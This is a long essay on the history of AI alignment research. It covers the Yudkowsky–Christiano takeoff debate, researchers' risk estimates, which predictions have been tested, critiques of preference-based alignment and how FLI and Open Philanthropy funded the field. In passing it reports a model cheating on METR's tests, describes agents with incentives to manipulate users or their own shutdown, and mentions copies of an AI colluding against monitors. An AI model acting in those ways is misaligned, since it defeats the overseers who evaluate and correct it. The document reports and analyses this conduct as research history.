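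He thought self-improvement might have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has almost certainly died out after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, a single neutron has on average about 22,000 descendants by then. A tiny improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might likewise have enormous consequences.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful from the start. Yudkowsky replied that humans still prove that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

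Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AI's effect on the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from changing much, since designing a vaccine already takes only a day but getting permission to sell it takes years. Christiano found it improbable that every country would refuse better factories, solar panels and robots.

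World output is therefore a poor measure of what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. If Yudkowsky was right about regulation, economic growth could stay ordinary even while AI improved as smoothly as Christiano expected. Other researchers have argued that AI could bring the world to a point of no return before growth accelerates.

Christiano also suggested measuring the speed of AI research. At some point AI would double the field's rate of progress. Six months later it might double the rate again, and three months after that, again. If these intervals keep halving, starting from twelve months, they add up to only 24 months, so his gradual takeoff also ends in an explosion. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting to see it coming, though he gave a sudden takeoff a probability of about 30%.

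### Known methods, theory and trial and error

Yudkowsky thought the neural networks of 2021 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, which gave them an odd kind of intelligence wherever there was enough data. He expected the dangerous AI to have a deeper generality, like that of humans, and to appear first as a research prototype. Christiano answered that the technology behind useful AI and dangerous AI was "all the same stuff". He argued that by the time it became dangerous, an industry would have invested trillions of dollars in it, and nobody could easily leap ahead.

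Supporters of the newer schools were not especially confident that known methods would be enough to produce general AI. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, told AI Impacts in a 2019 interview that he thought it only 10–20% likely that general AI would come from small variations on existing techniques with far more data and computing power. Rohin Shah, a fellow student who summarised the interviews in his newsletter, put the chance at about 30%.

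Russell's expectations are less clear. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli (2022) understood him to think that assistance games would help mainly if deep learning did not lead to general AI. They put the probability that it would at about 95% and over 80%. Thomas added that the hard part would then be getting a network to try to maximise a person's reward at all, which an assistance game assumes. This account is second-hand, and Russell's group has since trained its Minecraft assistant with neural networks.

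The schools also disagreed about how much trial and error could achieve. As Rohin Shah summarised Christiano's interview, machine-learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, but MIRI expects that approach to produce only solutions that appear to work. Christiano thought researchers usually solve a well-defined algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are weak evidence that alignment is too hard. Shah objected that alignment is not yet such a problem, because nobody can say precisely what it means for a system to be "trying" to do something.

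Shah also doubted that theorems about ideal agents would apply to trained systems, which he saw as more like collections of rules of thumb that happened to earn reward.

In November 2021 Shah and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to save the world would have to foresee obstacles and plan around them, which rules of thumb cannot do. Shah agreed that such planning is what makes AI dangerous. But he expected the rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to planning, which would give people time to study the intermediate systems.

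Ngo had suggested using a limited AI to do alignment research before anyone built a dangerous one. Yudkowsky replied that an AI good enough at this research to save the world would already be dangerous, and compared the idea to asking for "nonwet water". He thought optimists kept their proposals vague to avoid facing this, imagining an AI that could design molecular machines when asked about its power but one that gave a mathematician a hint when asked about its safety.

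The complaint is fair, but Shah argued that if an AI only describes plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for those people to notice where it leads. Such a system would stay safe up to a higher level of intelligence than one that acts for itself. Neither side could establish whether that level is high enough to help much. Soares evidently shared Yudkowsky's view of the alternatives, since he titled his review of them *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

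### What should the machine be aligned to?

In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which researchers now call intent alignment. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned, because its motive is right. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of motive, which he considered urgent, from others such as working out what people really value.

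The robot in an assistance game has the right motive by definition and lacks only knowledge of what people prefer. Russell's group therefore studied how a well-meaning machine should learn those preferences, while Christiano studied how to make a trained network well-meaning in the first place. "Concrete Problems" focused on results, so it would count a robot breaking a vase as an accident, whatever the robot was trying to do.

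Wei Dai, an independent researcher, objected to Christiano's narrow definition, arguing that an AI that sincerely tried to help could still corrupt people's values. For example, it could give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or produce philosophical arguments that were persuasive but wrong. The definition treats these as failures of competence, which Wei Dai thought made them seem less important than they were. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest which research was urgent.

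MIRI's target changed. Yudkowsky had once proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. By the time Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, wrote about the institute's disagreement with Christiano, Yudkowsky preferred to start with an AI built for a limited task. A commenter on her essay described the strategy as building the minimum AI that could stabilise the world, then using the time gained to decide what to do with the future.

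This fits MIRI's view of takeoff. If one system may soon surpass all the others, its builders need it to do one decisive thing, such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and they can leave the question of human values for later. If many companies are building steadily better systems, an aligned AI has to compete with unaligned ones for years while doing whatever its users ask. So Christiano hoped to match the performance of unaligned AI, while MIRI hoped to beat it. Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either, since an aligned system would probably be more complex and so more expensive to design, maintain and protect.

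Christiano also required less of a solution than MIRI, which wanted to be sure that an AI would build its own successors well. He wanted only to leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as people are in now, since those systems would be better informed and more intelligent.

### How likely did researchers think a catastrophe was?

Besides Gleave and Shah, AI Impacts interviewed Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, who belonged to none of the schools. All four were optimists. They found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing or at least inconclusive, thought sudden jumps in progress unlikely, and mostly expected machine-learning researchers to work on the problems once there was more evidence of them.

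Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. One of his reasons was that very few dangers can be that large, since a hundred of them would leave less than 0.003% of the future's value. Some readers of Shah's newsletter objected that this reasoning helps people decide which possible worlds to plan for, but not which one they are in. Someone falling from a 90-storey building should plan for the chance that there is a net, but will probably still die. Christiano's 10% is therefore not an ordinary probability of catastrophe.

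Rohin Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe (one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects), even without further work by people focused on the long-term future. But he put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if AI progress was discontinuous, though with much less confidence. For both figures to hold, he must have given discontinuous progress a probability of at most one in seven. Much of his disagreement with MIRI was therefore about whether progress would be discontinuous.

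Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI suggested. Hanson expected general AI to take centuries and thought that roughly a hundred people were enough to monitor the problem for the time being.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a wider group of about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

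| | Too little technical research | AI not doing what its deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 20% | 30% |
| Mean answer | About 30% | About 40% |
| One of the lowest answers | 1.9% | 2% |
| One of the highest answers | 98% | 96% |

MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. But only five people said they worked there, 17 named no employer, and nobody named DeepMind, so the survey cannot provide a reliable average for each school. The result also depends heavily on how the people who did not reply would have answered. The mean for the whole group would be about 18% if they would have averaged 10% on the first question, and about 42% if they would have averaged 50%.

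Respondents also read the questions differently. One was unsure whether to count a future that was wonderful but could have been far better. Another answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because technical research was only one of many things that had to go right.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and the Oxford institute would put the first risk above 10%. In his survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that his prediction might also have been wrong when he made it.

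Another survey, in August 2020, went to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. This question covered more kinds of catastrophe than Bensinger's, so similar people should have given higher answers. But the two groups differed, and the wording may also have affected their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that apparently unimportant differences in phrasing change the answers in its own surveys of AI experts.

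These samples are too small and self-selected to show what a typical member of a school believed, but they do show that serious researchers disagreed enormously and that many inside the field were far more optimistic than MIRI. All of the estimates are also at least five years old.

### Which predictions have been tested?

The belief that known methods would achieve a lot has held up well. In 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, in a model not built specially for the competition.

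*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, they agreed that he would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two, if AI won gold. It did, so someone who had considered Christiano's view four times as likely as Yudkowsky's should now, on this evidence alone, consider it only twice as likely. If AI had not won gold, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

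The medal is stronger evidence of fast progress than of sudden progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Because a medal has a fixed threshold, even steady improvement leads to a sudden change from no medal to a medal.

Christiano also predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would improve gradually and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. He then considered OpenAI's new assistant, Codex, "still not useful". Five years later, even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours.

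This fits Christiano's view but is little evidence against Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said in the debate that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or improved massively within two. He could also imagine a "super Codex" in a world that still had no general AI. Christiano complained that someone who allows for so many outcomes cannot claim credit when one of them happens.

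Christiano's own prediction about Nvidia did badly. He expected competition to erode its large markup on AI chips, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, but Nvidia dominated the boom that followed. A company can evidently keep a large lead in a fast-growing industry for longer than he thought, though a commercial lead in chips is very different from one research group overtaking everybody else. Hanson's comparison of the AI boom with earlier ones that came to little has held up even less well.

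The evidence for the optimists' trust in machine-learning researchers is mixed. Developers have worked on reward hacking for years, but GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated in METR's tests. MIRI doubted that researchers' solutions would keep working in more capable systems, not that researchers would try to find them. Nobody has yet been able to test whether such solutions hold up in a system more capable than its overseers in every respect.

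The predictions about takeoff remain untested and may be impossible to test in time. Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until the end, so ordinary growth cannot refute him. Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but noted that Yudkowsky could win only once the catastrophe had happened. Yudkowsky said he would accept 10% growth clearly caused by AI as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted, but no such growth has happened yet.

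## What did all the schools still assume in common?

The schools argued about takeoff and method, but their early texts share four assumptions: that the central problem is technical, that success means satisfying somebody's objective or preferences, that the right case to start with is one system serving one principal (the person it acts for), and that the people who build AI will be the ones to make it safe.

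Amodei and colleagues blamed accidents on "poor design of real-world AI systems". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the alignment problem as a game with "two agents, human and robot". On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Christiano called an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do".

| Assumption | "Concrete Problems" | Christiano's definition | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central problem is technical | Faulty objectives and faulty learning cause accidents | The AI may have the wrong motive | Alignment is a game with a mathematical solution |
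| Success means satisfying somebody | The designer's objective | What the operator wants | The person's reward |
| One system and one principal come first | One robot and its designer | One AI and one operator | One robot and one person |
| Developers solve the problem | They improve the objective or the training | They build an AI that tries to help | They build a robot that can play the game |

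MIRI had stated the last assumption most bluntly. In Open Philanthropy's record of the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky says that civilization does not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI, and concludes, "our mission: just go do it". He planned to gather people who could map out all the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them. "Concrete Problems" also addressed builders, but a whole profession of them instead of one institute.

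### Where the schools made exceptions

None of the newer schools claimed that technical work would be enough. In a talk on the state of the field, Christiano presented alignment as one part of "the broader project of making AI go well", and "Concrete Problems" left misuse and fairness to other researchers. Dividing the work this way is easier to defend than treating everything else as secondary. Raji and Dobbe's objection applies to both positions, because they doubt that anyone can separate a system's technical faults from the organisation that runs it.

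Christiano's definition is also a partial exception to the second assumption. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he allows an aligned AI to make moral and psychological mistakes as well as mistakes about what its operator wants. Under his definition, an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants is therefore aligned even if the outcome is bad.

The third assumption attracted criticism early. Debate uses two AI systems, but they serve one judge. Russell's group later studied assistance games with several people, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* has a section on whether "single/single delegation", from one person to one system, is an adequate model. It also covers cases with many systems, many people or both, though it too starts with the single/single case.

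The third and fourth assumptions have a partly documented common source. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two principal-agent problems, in which someone relies on an agent who may have other aims. A project's sponsors must control its developers, and the developers must control the AI. Christiano later recalled adopting his usage of "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion in which someone from MIRI suggested the term for the second problem. He thought he had probably misunderstood the suggestion, but the definition he took from the exchange has one principal and one AI, like Bostrom's second problem.

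### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers the most systematic criticism of the second assumption. It uses "preferentist" for four views: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. It names assistance games and RLHF as methods that rely on the first view. The second view resembles MIRI's picture of advanced AI.

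Their objection to the first view concerns human error. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that a person makes choice c with probability proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the choice's expected utility to that person and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5. RLHF uses this formula with β set to 1 for comparisons.

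This treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones, such as answering differently when a question is reworded or fearing losses more than they value equal gains. A program could try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences, but the same behaviour fits more than one explanation. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves βU unchanged, so a person who reliably chooses what they like looks exactly like one who reliably chooses what they hate. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring the simpler explanation does not solve this, so a program needs some prior assumption about how people reason.

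Against the second view, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not be able to rank every pair of options. The usual argument for requiring a complete ranking is that others could exploit an agent without one. Suppose someone prefers a good concert ticket to a ticket for a worse seat, but cannot rank either ticket against a restaurant meal. If they hold the good ticket, they might swap it for the meal and then swap the meal for the worse ticket, ending up with something they like less than what they started with. Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can prevent this by following a simple rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down.

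This matters for safety because an agent that ranks everything has a reason to interfere with what people ask of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant scores 10 for answering a trivia question and 4 for fixing a program, and wants the highest total. It can raise its total by steering its user towards trivia. This generalises MIRI's shutdown problem, in which the agent has a reason to make people press its shutdown button or to keep them from pressing it. An assistant that had preferences within each task, but no preference between a day of trivia and a day of programming, would have no such incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale. They also accept that uncertainty about the objective, as in an assistance game, might remove some bad incentives.

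Their case against the third view is that preferences change. People learn, take up new ways of life, and adapt to oppressive conditions or addictive products. If an assistant serves only a person's current preferences, it may shift them in ways the person would not endorse. If it serves the preferences of past, present and future selves together, somebody has to decide how much each self counts. Expected utility theory cannot help with that decision, because it covers how to pursue preferences and not which ones to have.

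Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant. It would not claim certainty about what a person wants, or about which option is best when a choice is really hard. It would let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and might refuse a request to harm someone else. They concede that RLHF already works somewhat like this. For example, OpenAI's contractors judged whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than saying what they personally wanted. So the criticism applies more to how developers describe RLHF than to what it trains.

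The fourth view is the most vulnerable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that RLHF with many contributors amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 60 of 100 contractors rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. The reward model would favour B, although a majority put A first. This may be a reasonable compromise, but a developer who just pools the data adopts it without choosing it.

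They prefer contractualism, in which people with different values negotiate standards that each can accept. For example, most users might like a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. Where people have not reached an agreement, an AI could follow the agreement they would reach if they negotiated.

That brings back some of the old difficulty, because a machine can't work out what people would agree to without a lot of information about what they want. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximating the ideal agreement with methods that use fewer resources, chosen according to the time and information available. It assumes that the agreement should maximise mutual benefit, and measures benefit by people's preferences or welfare, though it mentions other possibilities.

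A defender of Russell could also reply that preferences cover everything a person cares about, including fairness and other people's welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a model of this kind and object that it cannot distinguish a decent social norm from an oppressive one that people have absorbed. This is a good objection to treating preferences as the final standard but a weaker one to learning from them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would themselves keep preferences as evidence of people's values.

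### Which of Yudkowsky's ideas did the newer schools inherit?

Wei Dai has listed three founder effects that he attributes to Yudkowsky and considers harmful. The first is the plan to race to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one. The second is the belief that metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether any are true) is solved, and that researchers can therefore put off questions about values but must solve decision theory (how an agent should choose). The third is the belief that academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs, and that alignment researchers can solve the necessary philosophical problems along the way. Dai says he benefited from some of this, because he was already interested in decision theory and found a community that took his ideas seriously.

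The newer schools' founding papers contain no plan to win a race. Christiano wanted aligned AI to perform as well as unaligned AI, which assumes that others are building the unaligned kind, but any number of developers could use his methods. However, a reply in *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that some leaders of AI companies still believe they must build a friendly AI first. That would be hard to establish, since companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. Dai adds that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change this part of his legacy.

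The emphasis on decision theory was mostly confined to MIRI. Dai has observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he thinks Yudkowsky's influence is weak, show little public interest in it. He takes this as evidence that decision theory was central to the older programme because of who happened to start it. Another researcher replied that the subject comes up fairly often in private conversations with the companies' safety staff, mainly about whether copies of an AI might collude against the people monitoring them. This is a narrower concern than Dai's, which was that AI might be catastrophic unless researchers first solved decision theory completely.

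More than one school put off questions about values. Christiano left them out of his definition of alignment, partly because he expected them to need totally different techniques. The basic assistance game takes the person's reward as given, without assessing whether it is a good one. Neither choice depends on metaethics being solved. Because each school seems to have had its own reasons, this looks more like agreement than an idea inherited from MIRI, although Christiano worked closely enough with MIRI that nobody can rule out some influence.

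The third item is the hardest to judge. Dai says that alignment teams at AI companies have "virtually no professional philosophical oversight", and compares this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only exception he has named is Amanda Askell at Anthropic. The teams might lack philosophers because they inherited Yudkowsky's confidence, but machine-learning groups tend to hire people with machine-learning skills anyway. The comparison with physics is also debatable, because philosophers disagree about most of the questions an alignment team might bring them, whereas physicists agree about how fusion works.

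Some of Dai's critics defended the attitude. One argued that academic philosophy had lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science now supplies them. Another agreed that alignment researchers underestimate the problems, but thought it would be easier to teach them philosophy than to persuade established philosophers to change subjects. A third expected no one to find a solution, because he believed that no correct system of ethics exists.

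### Did everyone start from the same books?

The opening post of a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people concerned about AI risk, made a broader version of Dai's complaint. It argued that people in AI safety didn't think outsiders were worth talking to until they had accepted "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky". Researchers who start from the same books are likely to make the same mistakes. As an example, the post cited Ben Garfinkel's argument that the classic case for a sudden takeoff did not properly separate a jump to human-level AI from a later jump to superintelligence. The post suggested asking biologists, economists or philosophers to think about advanced AI without first teaching them the field's concepts.

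One commenter answered that many safety researchers, perhaps most, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views and accepted only parts of them, naming Russell, Amodei and Christiano among others. Irving offered himself as a counterexample because he had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and, although he knew of MIRI, did not like its approach. He had brought different tools, notably an understanding of numerical algorithms, which gave him a sense of how methods behave when their components make small errors.

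This is first-hand evidence that someone could reach the field by another route, and debate grew partly out of that work. But Irving also said he had not held developed views for long before he spent months talking to Christiano. He thought many of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions were easy to repair to allow for such errors. He therefore disagreed with the founders about method from the start but accepted much of their account of the danger, which is compatible with the original complaint. The post's author replied that people like Irving seemed rare. Irving said part of his job was to create more of them, and pointed to his work at OpenAI on bringing social scientists into safety research.

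A shared vocabulary can also be an advantage. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) recalls that the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language used to puzzle machine-learning researchers, because they treated goals as reward functions. Alignment researchers could already talk about instructions, and about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Language models later made both ideas commonplace. Ngo now regrets the effort he and others spent translating such concepts into machine-learning terms.

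Ngo thinks the alignment community has since made the same mistake. He finds many of its standard terms too vague for clear thinking, including "scheming", "alignment research" itself and "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. He also thinks the most original ideas now come from outside the main safety organisations, for example from people who study a language model's behaviour as a set of personas and from MIRI's former agent-foundations team. This is contestable, since at least one commenter doubted that the work on personas had produced anything of value. If Ngo is right, the field still had dissenters in 2026, but its main organisations were slow to learn from them.

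### How separate are safety and ethics research?

The only large-scale measurement in this area concerns the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the two fields explain failure differently. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for social institutions that reproduce old injustices.

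They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts and discarded papers whose main contribution was to neither field, leaving 6,442. Each paper's score is the fraction of its keywords that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Only papers that score exactly 1 count as pure safety, and only those that score exactly 0 count as pure ethics.

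| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship. They report that 83.1% of collaborations overall were within one field, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can exceed both of the others because a collaboration between the two fields counts once overall but appears in both fields' totals. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, would be within one field.

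The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation excludes collaborations involving mixed authors, who make up 51% of the authors in the network. The result therefore shows that specialists rarely collaborate across fields, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations within one field, but it does not show that four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one field. However, a single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and the lists overlap in places. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term.

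The study's other main claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller repeated this in the abstract of the version published in July 2026, but their detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the few prolific people who connect any research network, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

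Their evidence on distance is somewhat better. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the same number of steps connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were on average harder to reach from each other than from safety researchers.

These results fit the complaint that safety researchers treat their problem as technical and leave its social side to others, but they don't show how much safety researchers agree with each other. A MIRI theorist and an engineer training models by debate would both count as safety authors even if they disagreed strongly, and two people who never wrote a paper together might hold identical views. The study also omits preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument between the schools took place. Its safety keywords came from surveys organised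 around the five problems in "Concrete Problems", so it treats the field as a single category even though the field's unity is in question.

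## How far did the rival schools share funders, forums and people?

Researchers in rival schools may share assumptions because the same donors paid them, they met in the same places, or they had worked together. Grant records, conference pages and author lists document much of this overlap from about 2013 to 2021. In those years Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, funded work at MIRI, Russell's centre and OpenAI. Four of the six researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems" advised Open Philanthropy. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it a $30 million grant.

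### The first grants

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held the first formal competition for AI safety grants. Elon Musk provided about $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after concluding that promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants won a total of about $7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

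The winners included MIRI and the founders of two of the newer schools, and their proposals already differed in method. Russell promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning" in his proposal, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. His group published its first paper on assistance games the next year. MIRI planned to build simplified models of the safety problems that very powerful AI would raise, including better models of corrigible agents, according to the institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*.

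Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed studying systems that do what a human operator would have decided if involved. He saw that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might be unable to judge the work unaided. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, described Christiano's answer to the second problem, in which a person uses one AI to evaluate a more capable one, then uses that one to train the next. This is close to iterated amplification, and the paper on it appeared two years later.

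The table lists these grants and the main ones that Open Philanthropy made to the schools afterwards.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Stuart Russell | $342,727 | A mathematical framework for aligning a machine's values with people's |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | MIRI | $299,310 | Research on its technical agenda, with $49,310 of the total for AI Impacts |
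| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Paul Christiano | $50,000 | Human oversight of systems too complex to judge unaided |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Jacob Steinhardt | $88,050 | A summer school in applied rationality |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre (CHAI) | $5,555,550 over five years | To establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier to enter |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | Doubt about its own criticisms of MIRI, and a wish for more researchers and approaches |
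| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | A part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive outside review of one MIRI result |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same advantages and drawbacks as before |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $11,955,246 over five years | More research and student training |

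FLI funded work well beyond the rival schools. The four grants from 2015 add up to about $780,000, roughly a ninth of the money it awarded. Other winners studied legal liability, autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on the economy, and Nick Bostrom won $1.5 million for a research centre at Oxford. Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

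Amodei helped choose the winners as an adviser to Open Philanthropy on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. It did not name the proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether he helped his future collaborators or people with quite different ideas.

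Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, after FLI advised finalists that smaller funding requests were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might be one reason the winners included so little deep learning, which two of the newer schools would focus on.

### How rivals came to review MIRI

Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations contributed to the organization's decision to investigate AI risk and then to fund work on it. When it considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016, however, it asked researchers with a different approach to examine MIRI's work.

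MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei were the technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed the fifth, which was not yet written up. The staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. "Concrete Problems", which all four advisers co-wrote, came out that June, two months before the grant.

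Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that this agenda had less potential to reduce AI risk than other research Open Philanthropy might support. It compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

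Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven outside computer science professors and a graduate student, and they too found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", so the criticism did not come only from a rival school. The exception was a paper about software that can reason about its own proofs, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. But the outside academics were asked to judge MIRI's progress. The four advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff were the main judges of whether agent foundations mattered for safety, and through that judgment MIRI's competitors had real influence over its budget.

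MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The prediction may have been correct, but it also meant that an unfavourable review could only be weak evidence against MIRI.

Christiano had thought about these topics the longest of the four and was generally the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. He had also written papers with MIRI's researchers, and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff partly to avoid reviewing those papers. His example fits the idea that contact makes people more sympathetic, but people also tend to collaborate with those whose work they already value.

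Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. One reason was that MIRI disagreed with almost everyone else. It gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about general safety measures, and Open Philanthropy wanted somebody to study how standard approaches could go wrong. In the same month, Open Philanthropy awarded Russell's centre a grant worth about $1.1 million a year, more than twice as much.

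Open Philanthropy raised its funding for MIRI to $1.25 million a year in October 2017, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made other grants in the field. In 2020 it gave MIRI a further grant of about $7.7 million over two years.

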